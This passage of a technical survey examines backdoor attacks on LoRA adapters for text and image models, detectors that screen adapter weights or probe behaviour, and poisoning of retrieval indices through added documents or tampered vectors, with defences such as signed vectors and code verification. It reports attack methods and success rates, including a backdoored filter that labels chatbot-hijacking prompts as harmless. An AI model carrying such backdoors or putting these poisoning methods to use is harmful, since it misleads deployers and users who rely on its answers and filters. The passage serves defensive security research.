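That wording allows for some loss, and another group's results suggest that merging is less dependable than it sounds. Chen, Sun and colleagues developed a method called CBA in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025, presented at NDSS 2026). It also starts from a public adapter whose training data the attacker doesn't have. They used another language model to write sample inputs for the adapter's task, recorded the adapter's answers, and trained a poisoned version on the result. They then blended the poisoned version with the original, keeping more of the original wherever it mattered most for the task.

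They applied CBA to six public adapters, including one that writes satirical news in Russian and one that turns questions into database queries. They compared CBA with simpler attacks on four of the six, and the table gives those results. One of the simpler attacks, "plain merging", adds a separately trained backdoor adapter to the clean one.

| Adapter's task | What the backdoor did | Task score, clean and altered | ASR | Rate without trigger | ASR of plain merging |
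|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether content is safe | Labelled harmful content as safe | 93.1%, 95.4% | 82.4% | 6.8% | 54.7% |
| General chat | Wrote negatively about a politician | 83.0%, 81.6% | 78.2% | 34.5% | 64.0% |
| Masking personal data | Left the data visible | 95.7%, 96.3% | 76.6% | 18.2% | 30.8% |
| Medical questions | Recommended a certain brand of medicine | 64.9%, 64.3% | 67.1% | 33.8% | 21.1% |

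The task scores use a different measure for each adapter, so only the two scores within a row are comparable. They barely changed, and two rose. Plain merging did worse than CBA on every adapter. This is relevant to LoRATK, which also merges by simple addition, although its backdoor adapter is a special one.

CBA's weakness is that the attacker's behaviour also appears without the trigger, which happened on about a third of trigger-free inputs for the chat and medical adapters. A medical adapter that keeps recommending the same brand would surely make somebody suspicious. Chen, Sun and colleagues also tried a version that favoured success over stealth. Its success rate was 86% to 96%, but in three of the four adapters it misfired on 60% to 75% of inputs without the trigger. These attackers had to choose between a reliable backdoor and a stealthy one, whereas the altered fusion parameters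 of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next hardly ever produced the behaviour without the trigger.

### Adapters for image models

Lyu and colleagues wanted an adapter that would draw, say, one kind of object as advertised but something quite different when the description contained an ordinary-sounding trigger. They studied Stable Diffusion v1.5 and its larger successor SDXL 1.0, two open models that generate pictures from text descriptions. When they simply trained an adapter on a mixture of normal and poisoned examples, the attacker's picture appeared in only 5.4% of cases on the first model and 4.9% on the second. The normal and triggered descriptions were so similar that the adapter, with its limited capacity, could not learn to treat them differently.

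Lyu and colleagues' method, MasqLoRA, adds a training objective that pushes the meaning of the trigger away from that of the normal description. Their paper, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, reports an attack success rate of 99.8% on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judging whether each picture showed what the attacker wanted. On v1.5, the usual score for how well pictures match ordinary descriptions fell only slightly, from 32.36 to 31.42.

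Earlier attacks that altered the whole image model reached between 75.2% and 98.3% in the same comparison, so an attacker loses no effectiveness by using the small adapter file, which people download more readily. The altered adapter for Stable Diffusion v1.5 had 28 million parameters, two and a half times as many as the clean one, but adapters vary so much in size that this would be a poor warning sign on its own.

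### How far a trigger spreads

A backdoor may respond to more than the exact phrase its author chose, and the more it responds to, the more likely a tester is to find it by chance. Lelle's *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (May 2026) examined this with an adapter that makes Qwen 2.5 1.5B label each user prompt as harmless or as an attempt to hijack a chatbot with planted instructions. The attacker is the adapter's publisher, who controls its training but has no access to the victim's system. Lelle added a small share of mislabelled examples containing a trigger to the training data, and the adapter learned to label a hijacking attempt harmless whenever the trigger came before it.

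The strongest backdoors succeeded on all 60 hijacking prompts in the test. One of these adapters scored 95.7% on ordinary test prompts, the same as a clean adapter, so accuracy tests like this one would not reveal the backdoor. A company using the adapter as a filter would let through anyone who knew the trigger.

The trigger was a citation of an internet standard. Lelle then tried 42 phrases on the altered adapters. In the most heavily poisoned one, citations of other standards from the same series set off the backdoor 96% of the time on average, compared with only 17% for citations of other organisations' standards with the same kind of numbered section. The adapter had learned to react to the name of the series and largely ignored the form of the citation. A tester can't count on catching such a backdoor with a general set of official-looking references, because the reaction may be weak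 unless one of them names the right series.

Lelle's other experiments show that this result depends on the model and the trigger. In Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model, the same training data produced a strong backdoor in two of three runs and one that worked about 30% of the time in the third. The two strong backdoors responded mainly to a short, common word at the start of the trigger. Phrases beginning with that word activated them 84% to 90% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for other phrases. Even a nonsense phrase whose first word only began with the same letters worked at least 85% of the time.

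The Qwen 1.5B adapters behaved differently again with a longer trigger made of everyday words, which had an average attack success rate of 79.4%. Slightly reworded versions of the trigger worked 58% to 70% of the time, and no other category of phrase got above 3%. Lelle acknowledges that nobody can yet explain why a model responds to one part of a trigger and not another. A defender therefore can't predict which phrases to try.

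Larger models do not seem to be safer. Qwen 2.5 7B needed fewer poisoned examples than the 1.5B version before the backdoor became reliable. This pattern may not hold for other attacks. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, found that attack success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with size, and that some attacks that worked on earlier models no longer worked on recent ones.

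### Looking for backdoors in the weights

Screening has to work without the trigger, which only the attacker knows. One way to do this is to look for traces of a backdoor in the adapter's weights, without running the model. PEFTGuard (2025) trains a classifier on an adapter's parameters. A later detector, described in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026), summarises each adapter in only 20 numbers.

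The numbers come from the correction $\mathbf{B}\mathbf{A}$, which splits into at most $r$ independent patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. If 16 patterns are equally strong, each accounts for about 6% of the total strength. If one has strength 10 and the other fifteen have strength 1, the strongest accounts for 10 out of 25, or 40%. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues suspected that a backdoor would look more like the second case, because it is a simple rule linking a trigger to a response.

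Their detector measures five things for each matrix:

- the largest singular value;
- the overall size of the correction;
- the share of the total that belongs to the strongest pattern;
- how evenly the strengths are spread (their entropy);
- how far the most extreme entries stand out from the rest (kurtosis).

It does this for four matrices in one layer, which makes 20 numbers. The matrices are part of attention, the mechanism through which a model relates each token to the others. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then weights the numbers and combines them into a score between 0 and 1. Adapters that score above a threshold are classified as poisoned.

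Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested the detector on adapters for three base models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. For each model, they set the detector's weights and threshold using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on another 50 clean and 50 poisoned ones. It made no mistakes on any of the three models.

The detector's perfect score on 300 adapters came from a fairly easy test. The adapters all had the same rank, and the detector examined a single late layer. When the group tried other layers, clean and poisoned adapters differed much less in the early ones. The poisoned adapters used just two kinds of trigger, both of which also appeared in the detector's training data. The test therefore shows that the detector can identify new examples of attacks it was trained on.

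The detector also has to be set up again for each base model. In a wider comparison of 2,104 adapters, the base model affected the measurements far more than the presence of a backdoor did, and the most useful statistic differed from model to model. Screening adapters for a new model first requires collecting or making several hundred labelled examples, including poisoned ones.

Lelle tried a version that needs less computation. It calculates the size of the correction to each matrix that the adapter changes, then measures how much these sizes vary across the adapter. This takes less than a second on an ordinary processor. On 4 clean and 30 poisoned adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the variation was higher in every poisoned adapter than in any clean one, but only by about 1% in the closest case. That gap is smaller than the spread among the four clean adapters.

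The method then failed on Qwen 2.5 7B, where its AUC fell from 1 to 0.65 on 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so a perfect detector has an AUC of 1 and a coin toss 0.5. The best of the 18 other statistics that Lelle tried reached 0.70 and caught 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters without a false alarm. The random numbers used to start training affected the weights more than the poisoning did, so two clean adapters could differ more than a clean and a poisoned one. On Llama 3.2 1B, the original statistic was close to chance (0.56), while a related one perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones.

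A change in adapter rank also made the test fail. When Lelle applied the threshold for rank 16 to adapters of other ranks for the same model, it missed all three poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all three clean ones at rank 32. This is easy to fix by setting a separate threshold for each rank, because adapter files normally come with a record of their rank.

The two studies also differ on what a poisoned adapter looks like. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the overall size of the correction was the least informative of their statistics, while measures of its shape, such as the share of the strongest pattern, were the most informative. Lelle found nearly the opposite, with size the most informative and most measures of concentration scoring between 0.5 and 0.78. The studies used different tasks, models and choices of matrices, so both findings may hold for the adapters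 tested. Neither seems to give a general sign of a backdoor.

Lelle replaced the output of selected parts of one poisoned adapter with the output of a clean one to see how this affected the backdoor. Replacing the output in the feed-forward part of the model, which processes each token separately, cut the ASR from 73.3% to 3.3%. The same replacement in one of the attention matrices never brought it below 46.7%. The experiment involved a single pair of adapters, but it suggests that a detector for general use should cover feed-forward matrices as well as the attention matrices that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues measure.

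### Probing the adapter's behaviour

The other way to screen an adapter is to run it and check whether any phrase makes it behave strangely. Lelle put each of about 20 phrases in front of the hijacking prompts in the test set and measured how often the adapter then classified them as harmless. If one phrase did this for 80% of the prompts and the other 19 never did, the average rate would be 4%, and the gap between the highest rate and the average would be 76 points. A large gap suggests a backdoor with a narrow trigger, while a raised average suggests one that reacts to many phrases.

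When the list included phrases close to the trigger, either measure separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the 4 clean ones, even if the trigger itself was not listed. When Lelle removed every phrase resembling the trigger, the gap missed 5 of the 30 poisoned adapters and the average missed 4. All the missed adapters had weak backdoors that worked only part of the time.

| Test | Base model | Clean and poisoned adapters | Result |
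|---|---|---|---|
| 20 weight statistics (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | Three models, each with its own detector | 50 and 50 per model | No errors |
| Variation in the size of the correction (Lelle) | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 and 30 | No errors |
| The same | Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 and 19 | AUC 0.65 |
| The same | Llama 3.2 1B | 3 and 3 | AUC 0.56 |
| Probing with phrases near the trigger (Lelle) | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 and 30 | No errors |
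| The same, with the 1.5B threshold | Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 and 6 | No errors |
| The same, with the 1.5B threshold | Llama 3.2 1B | 1 and 3 | No errors |
| Probing without phrases near the trigger | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 and 30 | Missed 4 or 5 |
| The same, with the longer trigger | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1 and 3 | Gap useless; average caught 2 of 3 |

Lelle concludes that probing is the method that carries over to other models, since the threshold set on Qwen 1.5B correctly classified all 11 adapters for the other two. That is a small sample, and only two of those adapters were clean. The lack of false alarms on Qwen 1.5B is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Lelle set the threshold just above the highest score among the same four clean adapters. In the experiment with the longer trigger, which used a longer list of phrases, a clean Qwen 1.5B adapter had a gap of 3.1 points, so the 2.5-point threshold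 would have flagged it.

Probing also suits this task unusually well because the adapter gives one of two answers and the tester knows which is right, so wrong answers are easy to count. For an adapter that writes free text, a tester would need another way to recognise a suspicious reply. Such a reply can look innocent, as the brand recommendations in the CBA experiments did.

Older detection methods also need to be used with care. Lelle tested one of them, STRIP, on three clean and three poisoned adapters. STRIP mixes extra text into an input and checks how steady the answer is, on the assumption that a backdoored model's answers will be unusually steady. In this small comparison, the clean adapters gave steadier answers, and STRIP ranked all three as more suspicious than any of the poisoned ones.

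### Whether screening is enough

There is a reasonable case for relying on screening. The weight tests take little compute, they need no knowledge of the trigger, and a hub could run them on every upload. From results on the small Qwen model, Lelle concluded that inspecting the weights was sufficient in that setting, but later parts of the same study severely limit that claim.

False alarms would be a problem at the scale of a hub, even with a very good detector. Suppose a hub screens 100,000 adapters, of which 100 are malicious, and the detector catches all 100 but also flags 1% of the clean ones. It would flag 1,099 adapters, of which only about one in eleven would be malicious, and somebody would have to examine the rest. None of the experiments is large enough to show that the false alarm rate is as low as 1%, since none tested a finished detector on more than 50 clean adapters per base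 model.

More seriously, nobody in these tests tried to fool the detector. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assumed the attacker would ignore it, and they expect that an attacker who took it into account could hide the tell-tale pattern, though this might make the backdoor somewhat less effective. Liu, Zhong and colleagues designed a variant of LoRATK to get past a defence that might otherwise have worked, and Chen, Sun and colleagues report that CBA makes altered adapters considerably harder to detect. No published experiment in this group tries these attacks against the 20-statistic detector or Lelle's tests. In their own trials, Li and colleagues found that defences built for one phase of fine-tuning "rarely generalize" to attacks from other phases.

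Screening therefore looks useful as a first filter that catches careless attackers and known methods, but neither a pass nor a valid signature on the file proves that an adapter is clean. For important applications, a deployer can avoid much of the uncertainty by training the adapter in-house on data it has checked.

An adapter that passes a test has also been cleared only for use on its own. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) describes adapters that look harmless when reviewed one by one but cause harm when used together. This is possible because LoRA adds each adapter's contribution to the weights. With two adapters, the model computes with $\mathbf{W} + \mathbf{B}_1\mathbf{A}_1 + \mathbf{B}_2\mathbf{A}_2$, and neither file contains that sum. Detectors that read one file at a time and probing tests that load one adapter at a time therefore never check the combined weights.

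Reviewing combinations of adapters takes much more work than reviewing individual files. A service with fifty adapters that applies one to each request has fifty cases to check. If users may combine any two, there are 1,225 pairs to check as well, and allowing three at a time adds another 19,600 cases. Both research groups calibrated the existing detectors on single adapters, so there is no baseline for what a normal combination looks like. The practical approach for now is to allow only a short list of combinations, test each as a new adapter, and repeat the test whenever one of its adapters changes.

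## Experiments on retrieval indices

A retrieval index keeps taking in new web pages, manuals or support tickets, so a deployer can't rely on a single screening, as it could with an adapter.

### How retrieval works

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model passages from an outside collection along with the user's question. The software first cuts each document into chunks, and operators usually choose the chunk size by trial. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, settled on 128 tokens, or roughly 100 English words.

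An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When a question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector too. The software finds the stored vectors at the smallest angles to it and puts the matching chunks, typically three to ten of them, into the prompt. Suppose a user asks how to reset a certain router. The right passage might lie at 40° from the question and a passage about a different router at 45°, in which case the right one ranks first by a margin of 5°. (Some services use the same kind of search to reuse a stored answer when a new question resembles an earlier one.)

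A vector of 1,024 numbers takes 4,096 bytes at full precision, so many stores keep a compressed code. Scalar quantisation rounds each number to one of 256 levels (SQ8) or 16 levels (SQ4), which reduces the vector to 1,024 or 512 bytes. Product quantisation (PQ) cuts the vector into short pieces and replaces each piece with the position of its closest match in a codebook, a fixed list of typical pieces. With eight numbers per piece and 256 entries in the codebook, the vector shrinks to 128 bytes. Binary codes keep only the sign of each number and also take 128 bytes.

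Comparing a question with every vector is slow in large collections, so they need a further shortcut. In *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026) measured 70.5 milliseconds per question for this full comparison across 500,000 documents, and 0.7 milliseconds for HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world). HNSW links each vector to some of its neighbours. A search starts at an entry point and follows the links towards the question, so it examines only a small part of the collection. Azure AI Search, Amazon OpenSearch Service, Elasticsearch and MongoDB Vector Search all use HNSW.

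An attacker can add or change documents and let the system process them as usual, or leave the text alone and alter the stored vectors so that the search returns the wrong passages. Altering vectors, unlike adding a document, requires write access to the store or to something that supplies its data.

### Adding documents

Research on poisoned documents for RAG largely starts with *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, then adds a few texts to the collection that are meant to make the system give that answer. The attacker cannot read the collection or query the language model. Zou and colleagues suggest Wikipedia as one place to add such texts, citing an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of its documents.

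The experiments used three collections of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts, with 100 target questions for each. The attacker added five texts per question. In the smallest collection, the system gave the attacker's answer to between 88% and 97% of the questions, depending on which of eight language models wrote the answers. The ranges for the other two were 93% to 99% and 89% to 96%. The attacker did not know which embedding model the system used in these tests, but the results were similar when the attacker did.

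An attack counted as successful if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the output. When people read the answers for one collection, most success rates were slightly lower, and none differed by more than eight points.

The setup favoured the attacker, though. The system retrieved five passages per question and the attacker had added five for each, so on the smallest collection 96% of the retrieved passages were the attacker's. The model rarely received anything that contradicted them. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the retrieved passages include more poisoned texts than correct ones.

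That claim is probably too strong. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) repeated the attack with one added passage per question, against a system that still retrieved five passages. The attacker's answer appeared in 60 of 100 outputs on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and in 64 of 100 on Natural Questions. On HotpotQA it appeared in 17 of 100 even without poisoned text, so the attack accounted for only part of the 60.

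### Why early attacks weaken in real systems

More seriously, the early experiments skipped the document processing that real systems do. Many of the test collections consist of very short texts, which don't need to be split into chunks. In a longer document, a chunk boundary can fall in the middle of the poisoned text, leaving two fragments that are each less likely to be retrieved or to affect the model's answer. Most of the early attacks also assumed that users would type the exact question the attacker had prepared for, but users phrase questions in their own words.

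Hu and colleagues tested four earlier attacks on a system that split text into 128-token chunks and retrieved three passages per question. The best of the four succeeded 54% of the time on questions about the Harry Potter stories, with Llama-3-8B generating the answers. Rewording the questions cut the success of the earlier attacks by a further 40% to 50%.

They then trained a small language model to write poisoned texts that survive both cutting and rewording. With one such text per question, the success rate rose to 88%, and it stayed between 86% and 92% when other models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the answers. Two common precautions helped a little. Having a second model reorder the retrieved passages lowered the rate to 78%, and having the system reword each question lowered it to 81%. Rewording the retrieved passages as well was the most effective form of rewording. A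 company that tests its own system with a well-known older attack and sees it fail may therefore wrongly conclude that the system is safe.

A larger collection gives some protection against attackers who don't know the question in advance. Chen, Wang and Zhang used the PoisonedRAG method to write poisoned texts for some questions on a topic, then asked 5,000 new questions on the same topic. With 10,000 documents in the collection, the search retrieved at least one poisoned text for 90.8% of the new questions. With 100,000 documents, the figure was 9.6%, because many more genuine documents competed for the same places. HNSW makes the attack harder still, since a search that visits few entries may never reach the poisoned one. In a test of another attack, designed for whole topics, on a collection of a million documents, the share of questions that retrieved poisoned documents was 17.4 percentage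 points lower with HNSW than with an exact search.

Attackers can also design documents for HNSW. When Chen, Wang and Zhang did this in a collection of two million Wikipedia documents, the search retrieved their documents for more than 72% of new questions. The attack made the model promote a chosen product or organisation in up to 31% of cases. Early experiments reported success rates of 90% or more, but only on questions that the attacker had prepared for individually.

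### What defences prevent and what they introduce

Most tests of a defence measure how many successful attacks it stops. To find out what else a defence changes, Dahal and Xiong answered each of 100 questions under four conditions: with and without poisoned passages, and with and without the defence.

One defence was an adapted version of TrustRAG, which filters out suspicious passages and has the model reconcile the rest with information from its training. On HotpotQA, with one poisoned passage per question, the attacker's answer appeared in 60 outputs both with and without the defence, because TrustRAG removed it from 20 outputs and introduced it into 20 others. Counting only the attacks it prevented would have suggested that TrustRAG reduced successful attacks by a third.

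Dahal and Xiong then read all 40 pairs of outputs that had changed. Of the 20 apparent preventions, 16 were real. Only 6 of the 20 apparent new failures were real, because in the other 14 the model mentioned the attacker's answer to question or reject it. So TrustRAG helped, but it also made the model give the attacker's answer to six questions on which the attack had previously failed.

GPT-4o mini scored every output by judging whether the answer endorsed the attacker's claim. On HotpotQA, endorsements fell from 35 without a defence to 11 with TrustRAG. The table gives both scores for Natural Questions, again with one poisoned passage per question.

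| Defence | Outputs containing the attacker's answer, of 100 | Outputs judged to endorse it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 42 |
| KeywordAgg (answers from each passage separately, then combines the keywords) | 42 | 20 |
| TrustRAG | 46 | 7 |
| An instruction to be wary of unreliable evidence | 70 | 55 |

KeywordAgg looks slightly better than TrustRAG on the first score and much worse on the second. The instruction to be wary worsened both scores. On HotpotQA, it raised the number of endorsements from 35 to 61.

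The judge often answered that it was uncertain, though when it gave a definite verdict on endorsement, it agreed with human readers in 64 of 69 cases. It could not decide whether TrustRAG's answers were correct for 147 of 200 ordinary HotpotQA questions, so it is unclear how much the defence reduces accuracy for people who are not under attack. The study also used adapted versions of the defences and only 100 questions per setting.

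Other defences look for unusual patterns in the similarity scores of the retrieved passages and refuse to answer if they find any. With one poisoned passage per question, two such detectors caught 59 of the 60 HotpotQA outputs that contained the attacker's answer. With five poisoned passages per question, they caught none of the 96 such outputs. A single poisoned passage stands out from the others, but when nearly all the passages come from the attacker, there are few others to compare them with.

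*Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence in which the model that writes the answer never reads the documents. One model extracts short factual claims from the passages, another checks whether separate sources support them, and only approved claims go further. Averaged over five collections, Confundo-type attacks succeeded 27.5% of the time with no defence, 26.0% with TrustRAG, 14.3% with RobustRAG (the source of KeywordAgg) and 2.1% with this design. TrustRAG had hardly any effect here, although it cut endorsements by two thirds in the HotpotQA test, so good results against one attack may not carry over to another.

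Yu and colleagues' system declines to answer 40% of ordinary questions. It answers about 49% of all questions correctly, compared with 53% for the undefended system, which answers the other 47% wrongly. Accepting more refusals to get fewer wrong answers may be worthwhile for medical questions but not for a shopping assistant. The system is most vulnerable to groups of poisoned documents that support one another, which got past the checking step in 70.3% of cases. Defences that rely on agreement between sources can fail when an attacker controls several of them.

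### Changing vectors and signing them

A reviewer could read the text of a poisoned document, but reading the documents would not reveal tampering that changed only their vectors.

*VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) surveyed the documentation of seven widely used vector stores: Qdrant, Pinecone, Weaviate, Milvus, Chroma, pgvector and the FAISS software library. Most authenticated users and encrypted data in transit. None had a built-in way to detect altered vectors, flag unusual ones on arrival, or prove where a vector came from, though operators can add such checks themselves. Wanger attributes the missing checks to the products' origins in search and recommendation, where the vectors were not confidential and nobody had much reason to attack them.

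*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits a property of high-dimensional space, where a few vectors can be close neighbours of a great many others. Malicious vectors equal to about 1% of a collection, added without knowing what users would ask, appeared in roughly 80% of top-ten results. In the most successful setting, the attack affected 94.4% of questions. The attacker needs anything from a full copy of the target's vectors to no access at all, since developers often download ready-made collections of text and vectors from hubs such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload an altered version. Adjusting the search to counter the effect either made results noticeably less accurate or gave little protection. Filtering out suspicious vectors worked against some routes of attack but not others.

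Wanger studied a different attack, in which an employee with write access hides confidential data in the index's vectors and smuggles it out while search keeps working normally. Statistical detectors caught the cruder alterations but did no better than chance on small rotations of the vectors. An attacker who knew how a detector worked could evade it while barely changing the vectors.

Wanger therefore proposes VectorPin, which attaches a signed record to each embedding (a chunk's vector). The record contains the name of the embedding model, a hash of the source text, a hash of the vector, the vector's format and length, and a timestamp. A program with the public key can tell whether the signature was forged, the vector was altered, the text was changed or the model is different. It can check the signature at every retrieval and compare the hashes during regular audits. These checks catch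 every alteration made after signing, including the small rotations.

Like a signature on a released model file, however, the signed record doesn't show that its contents were sound when they were signed. An attacker who has stolen the key, or who controls the program that creates and signs the vectors, can give a malicious vector a valid signature. If someone alters a document before the embedding model reads it, the model correctly processes the false text, and the resulting vector also gets a valid signature. An attacker could also copy a valid record, with its text and vector, to a different collection unless the operator includes an entry number in the signed data. Wanger acknowledges these limits and recommends separate controls on the earlier steps.

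Compression also limits VectorPin, whose signed hash covers the full-precision vector. In Wanger's tests, Qdrant kept the original vector and returned it on request but searched a compressed copy, so the signature would not reveal a change to the copy. A FAISS index with product quantization (PQ) stores only compressed codes, and a vector rebuilt from them cannot match the signed hash.

### Checking vectors against their text

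To deal with a compromised signer, someone has to work out independently what the vector should be. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) studied how to do this in *Signed but Steerable*. Both work for securagen.ai, which sells software in this area, and have released their code and data.

The attack scenario involves a device that answers questions without a network connection, for example at a remote industrial site. It receives updates as signed packages containing text and precomputed vectors, because computing vectors on a small machine is slow. In the researchers' earlier work, a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, took about 29 minutes to process 950 passages. The attacker is an insider with a valid key or someone who has broken into the publishing system. All the text passes review, but the attacker chooses the vectors.

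The obvious way to check a retrieval index is to recompute each vector from its text and compare it with the stored one. The two rarely match exactly even without tampering, because processors round differently and the result can depend on how many texts the machine processes at once. The verifier therefore has to accept vectors that are close enough, usually by setting a minimum cosine. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

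Feretzakis and Papaspyridis worked out exactly what this tolerance gives away. For a question $q$, let $\theta_g$ be the angle to the right passage and $\theta_c$ the angle to its closest competitor. The margin is the difference between them, $m(q) = \theta_c - \theta_g$. If the verifier accepts any cosine of at least $\tau$, the attacker can turn the competitor's vector towards the question by up to $\arccos\tau$ degrees, and the competitor takes first place if this is more than the margin. The share of questions exposed in this way, the hijack rate, is

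$$HR(\tau) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\mathbf{1}\left[\,m(q) < \arccos\tau\,\right]$$

where $Q$ is the set of questions for which the right passage normally ranks first, and the bracket counts as 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the router example the margin was 5°. A minimum cosine of 0.99 allows a turn of 8.1°, which would bring the wrong passage from 45° to about 37° and put it ahead of the right one at 40°. A minimum of 0.999 allows only 2.6°, which is not enough.

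On 300 test questions, the formula gave the same rates as simulated attacks at every tolerance, so an operator can measure the exposure of an index from honest vectors and a log of past questions. The next table gives the results for two embedding models on SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. The "wording unknown" columns are for an attacker who knows other questions about the same passage but not the user's actual words.

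| Minimum cosine | Angle allowed | BGE-M3 | MiniLM | BGE-M3, wording unknown | MiniLM, wording unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999976 | 0.04° | 0.49% | 0.24% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 24.6% | 16.8% | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 74.9% | 54.7% | 21.7% | 10.2% |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 99.6% | 91.9% | 62.2% | 30.8% |
| 0.904 | 25.3° | 100% | 98.4% | 81.2% | 44.0% |

The exposure rises quickly because the margins are small, with a median of 5.2° for BGE-M3 and 7.4° for MiniLM. The tolerance in the first row allows only for rounding differences between an ordinary PC processor and the Raspberry Pi's. Across five collections, this tolerance left up to 5.5% of questions exposed, but most of these involved two identical documents, where swapping one for the other does no harm. Without the duplicates, the highest figure was 1.2%.

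A verifier might have a practical reason to choose the last row, even though it looks very lax. Small devices often run the embedding model in INT8, a fast format that uses 8-bit whole numbers, and the resulting vectors can differ from the full-precision ones by tens of degrees. The minimum cosine had to be lowered to 0.904 to accept 99.9% of honest MiniLM vectors computed this way.

The formula assumes that the attacker will promote whichever passage comes second, but delivering a particular message is harder. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested this on the Raspberry Pi with 100 questions and a language model of 3 billion parameters. They added an editorial note stating that the requested information was unavailable, with a vector chosen to bring the note into the top three passages. With a minimum cosine of 0.999, the note reached the top three for 2% of questions and correct answers barely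 changed. With a minimum of 0.904, it reached the top three for 94% of questions, correct answers fell from 75 to 39, and refusals rose from 13 to 50.

### Why compressed vectors need a different check

A tolerance works even less well for compressed stores, because a vector rebuilt from its compressed code differs from the original. An audit that compares the rebuilt vector with a newly computed one must therefore allow for compression error as well. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis set the tolerance at the largest error among untampered vectors, then applied their formula to five collections and both embedding models.

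| Storage format | Largest honest error | Questions exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Half precision (two bytes per number) | 0.03° | 0–5.2% |
| SQ8 | 0.35–0.56° | 2.0–14.5% |
| SQ4 | 5.8–9.6° | 55–89% |
| PQ | 23–40° | 99.7–100% |
| Binary | 41–47° | 100% |

They also ran the attack on a FAISS index of 57,638 documents compressed with PQ. For each of 60 questions, they altered the stored codes of one irrelevant document. All 60 altered entries passed the audit, and in 25% of cases the document moved to first place (95% confidence interval 16% to 37%). That rate is lower than the 100% in the table, partly because a real attacker can only choose from the entries in the codebook. They used a simple method that makes one change at a time, so a better method might succeed more often.

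The verifier compares codes instead of vectors. It recomputes the vector from the text, compresses it with the same codebook, and checks whether the resulting code equals the stored one. An honestly computed code can still occasionally differ. Suppose SQ8 rounds down below 0.0200000 and up above it. If the publisher's machine computes 0.0199999 and the verifier's computes 0.0200001, the two get neighbouring codes from almost identical numbers. The verifier therefore marks an entry as ambiguous when its own number is very close to a boundary, and accepts the neighbouring code only for those entries. It then overwrites the accepted codes with its own, a step the paper calls canonicalisation.

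The experiments compared vectors computed on the GPU and CPU of a desktop PC and of an Apple laptop, and on the PC and a Raspberry Pi. Without any tolerance for ambiguous values, about 99% of SQ8 vectors from MiniLM and 91% of those from BGE-M3 matched. With a tolerance of a few millionths or less, every untampered vector passed. PQ and binary codes, for which a tolerance is useless, matched almost perfectly without one because their coarse rounding absorbs the tiny differences between machines. This makes them the easiest formats to check exactly.

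The check caught all 60 altered FAISS entries. An attacker who exploited only the ambiguous entries could hijack at most 0.16% of questions, and overwriting the codes prevents even those hijacks. A verifier could replace every code without comparing them first, which would protect the search equally well but would not reveal that someone had tampered with the store.

This protection works only if the verifier has the same embedding model and settings as the publisher, and a codebook from a trusted source other than the party it is checking. Somebody also has to protect the store after the audit. The main added work is recomputing the vectors. With MiniLM, this took 277 seconds for the 57,638 documents on a laptop's processor and 73 seconds for 1,745 short passages on the Raspberry Pi. Checking eight passages per second while the Pi was also answering questions slowed its language model by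 23% to 31%. A small device can avoid comparing codes by throwing away the publisher's vectors and using its own.

None of this shows that the text is true. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also tried using a language model to spot updates that changed a fact, but it did worse than chance (an AUC of 0.18) because it judged near-copies with one altered fact to be consistent with the original. Enforcing rules about who may change what worked better. Checks that included signatures, version numbers and, for any change to an existing passage, the approval of several editors rejected all 12 updates that broke those rules.

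### Links between entries

Checking codes does not detect tampering with the links that HNSW follows. An entry's code depends only on its text, the embedding model and the codebook, so a verifier can recompute it. Its links also depend on which other entries were in the index, the order in which they were added and the settings at the time. If someone removed the links leading to a safety notice, a search might never reach it, even though its text, vector and code would all pass verification.

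Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases*, protect the links by making the server prove each search. The data's owner hashes every entry together with its vector and its list of neighbours, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, and signs it. With each answer, the server returns the entries that the search visited and the extra hashes needed to recompute the signed one. The user's software checks them and repeats the search. The check fails if the server has altered a link or stopped early to save money.

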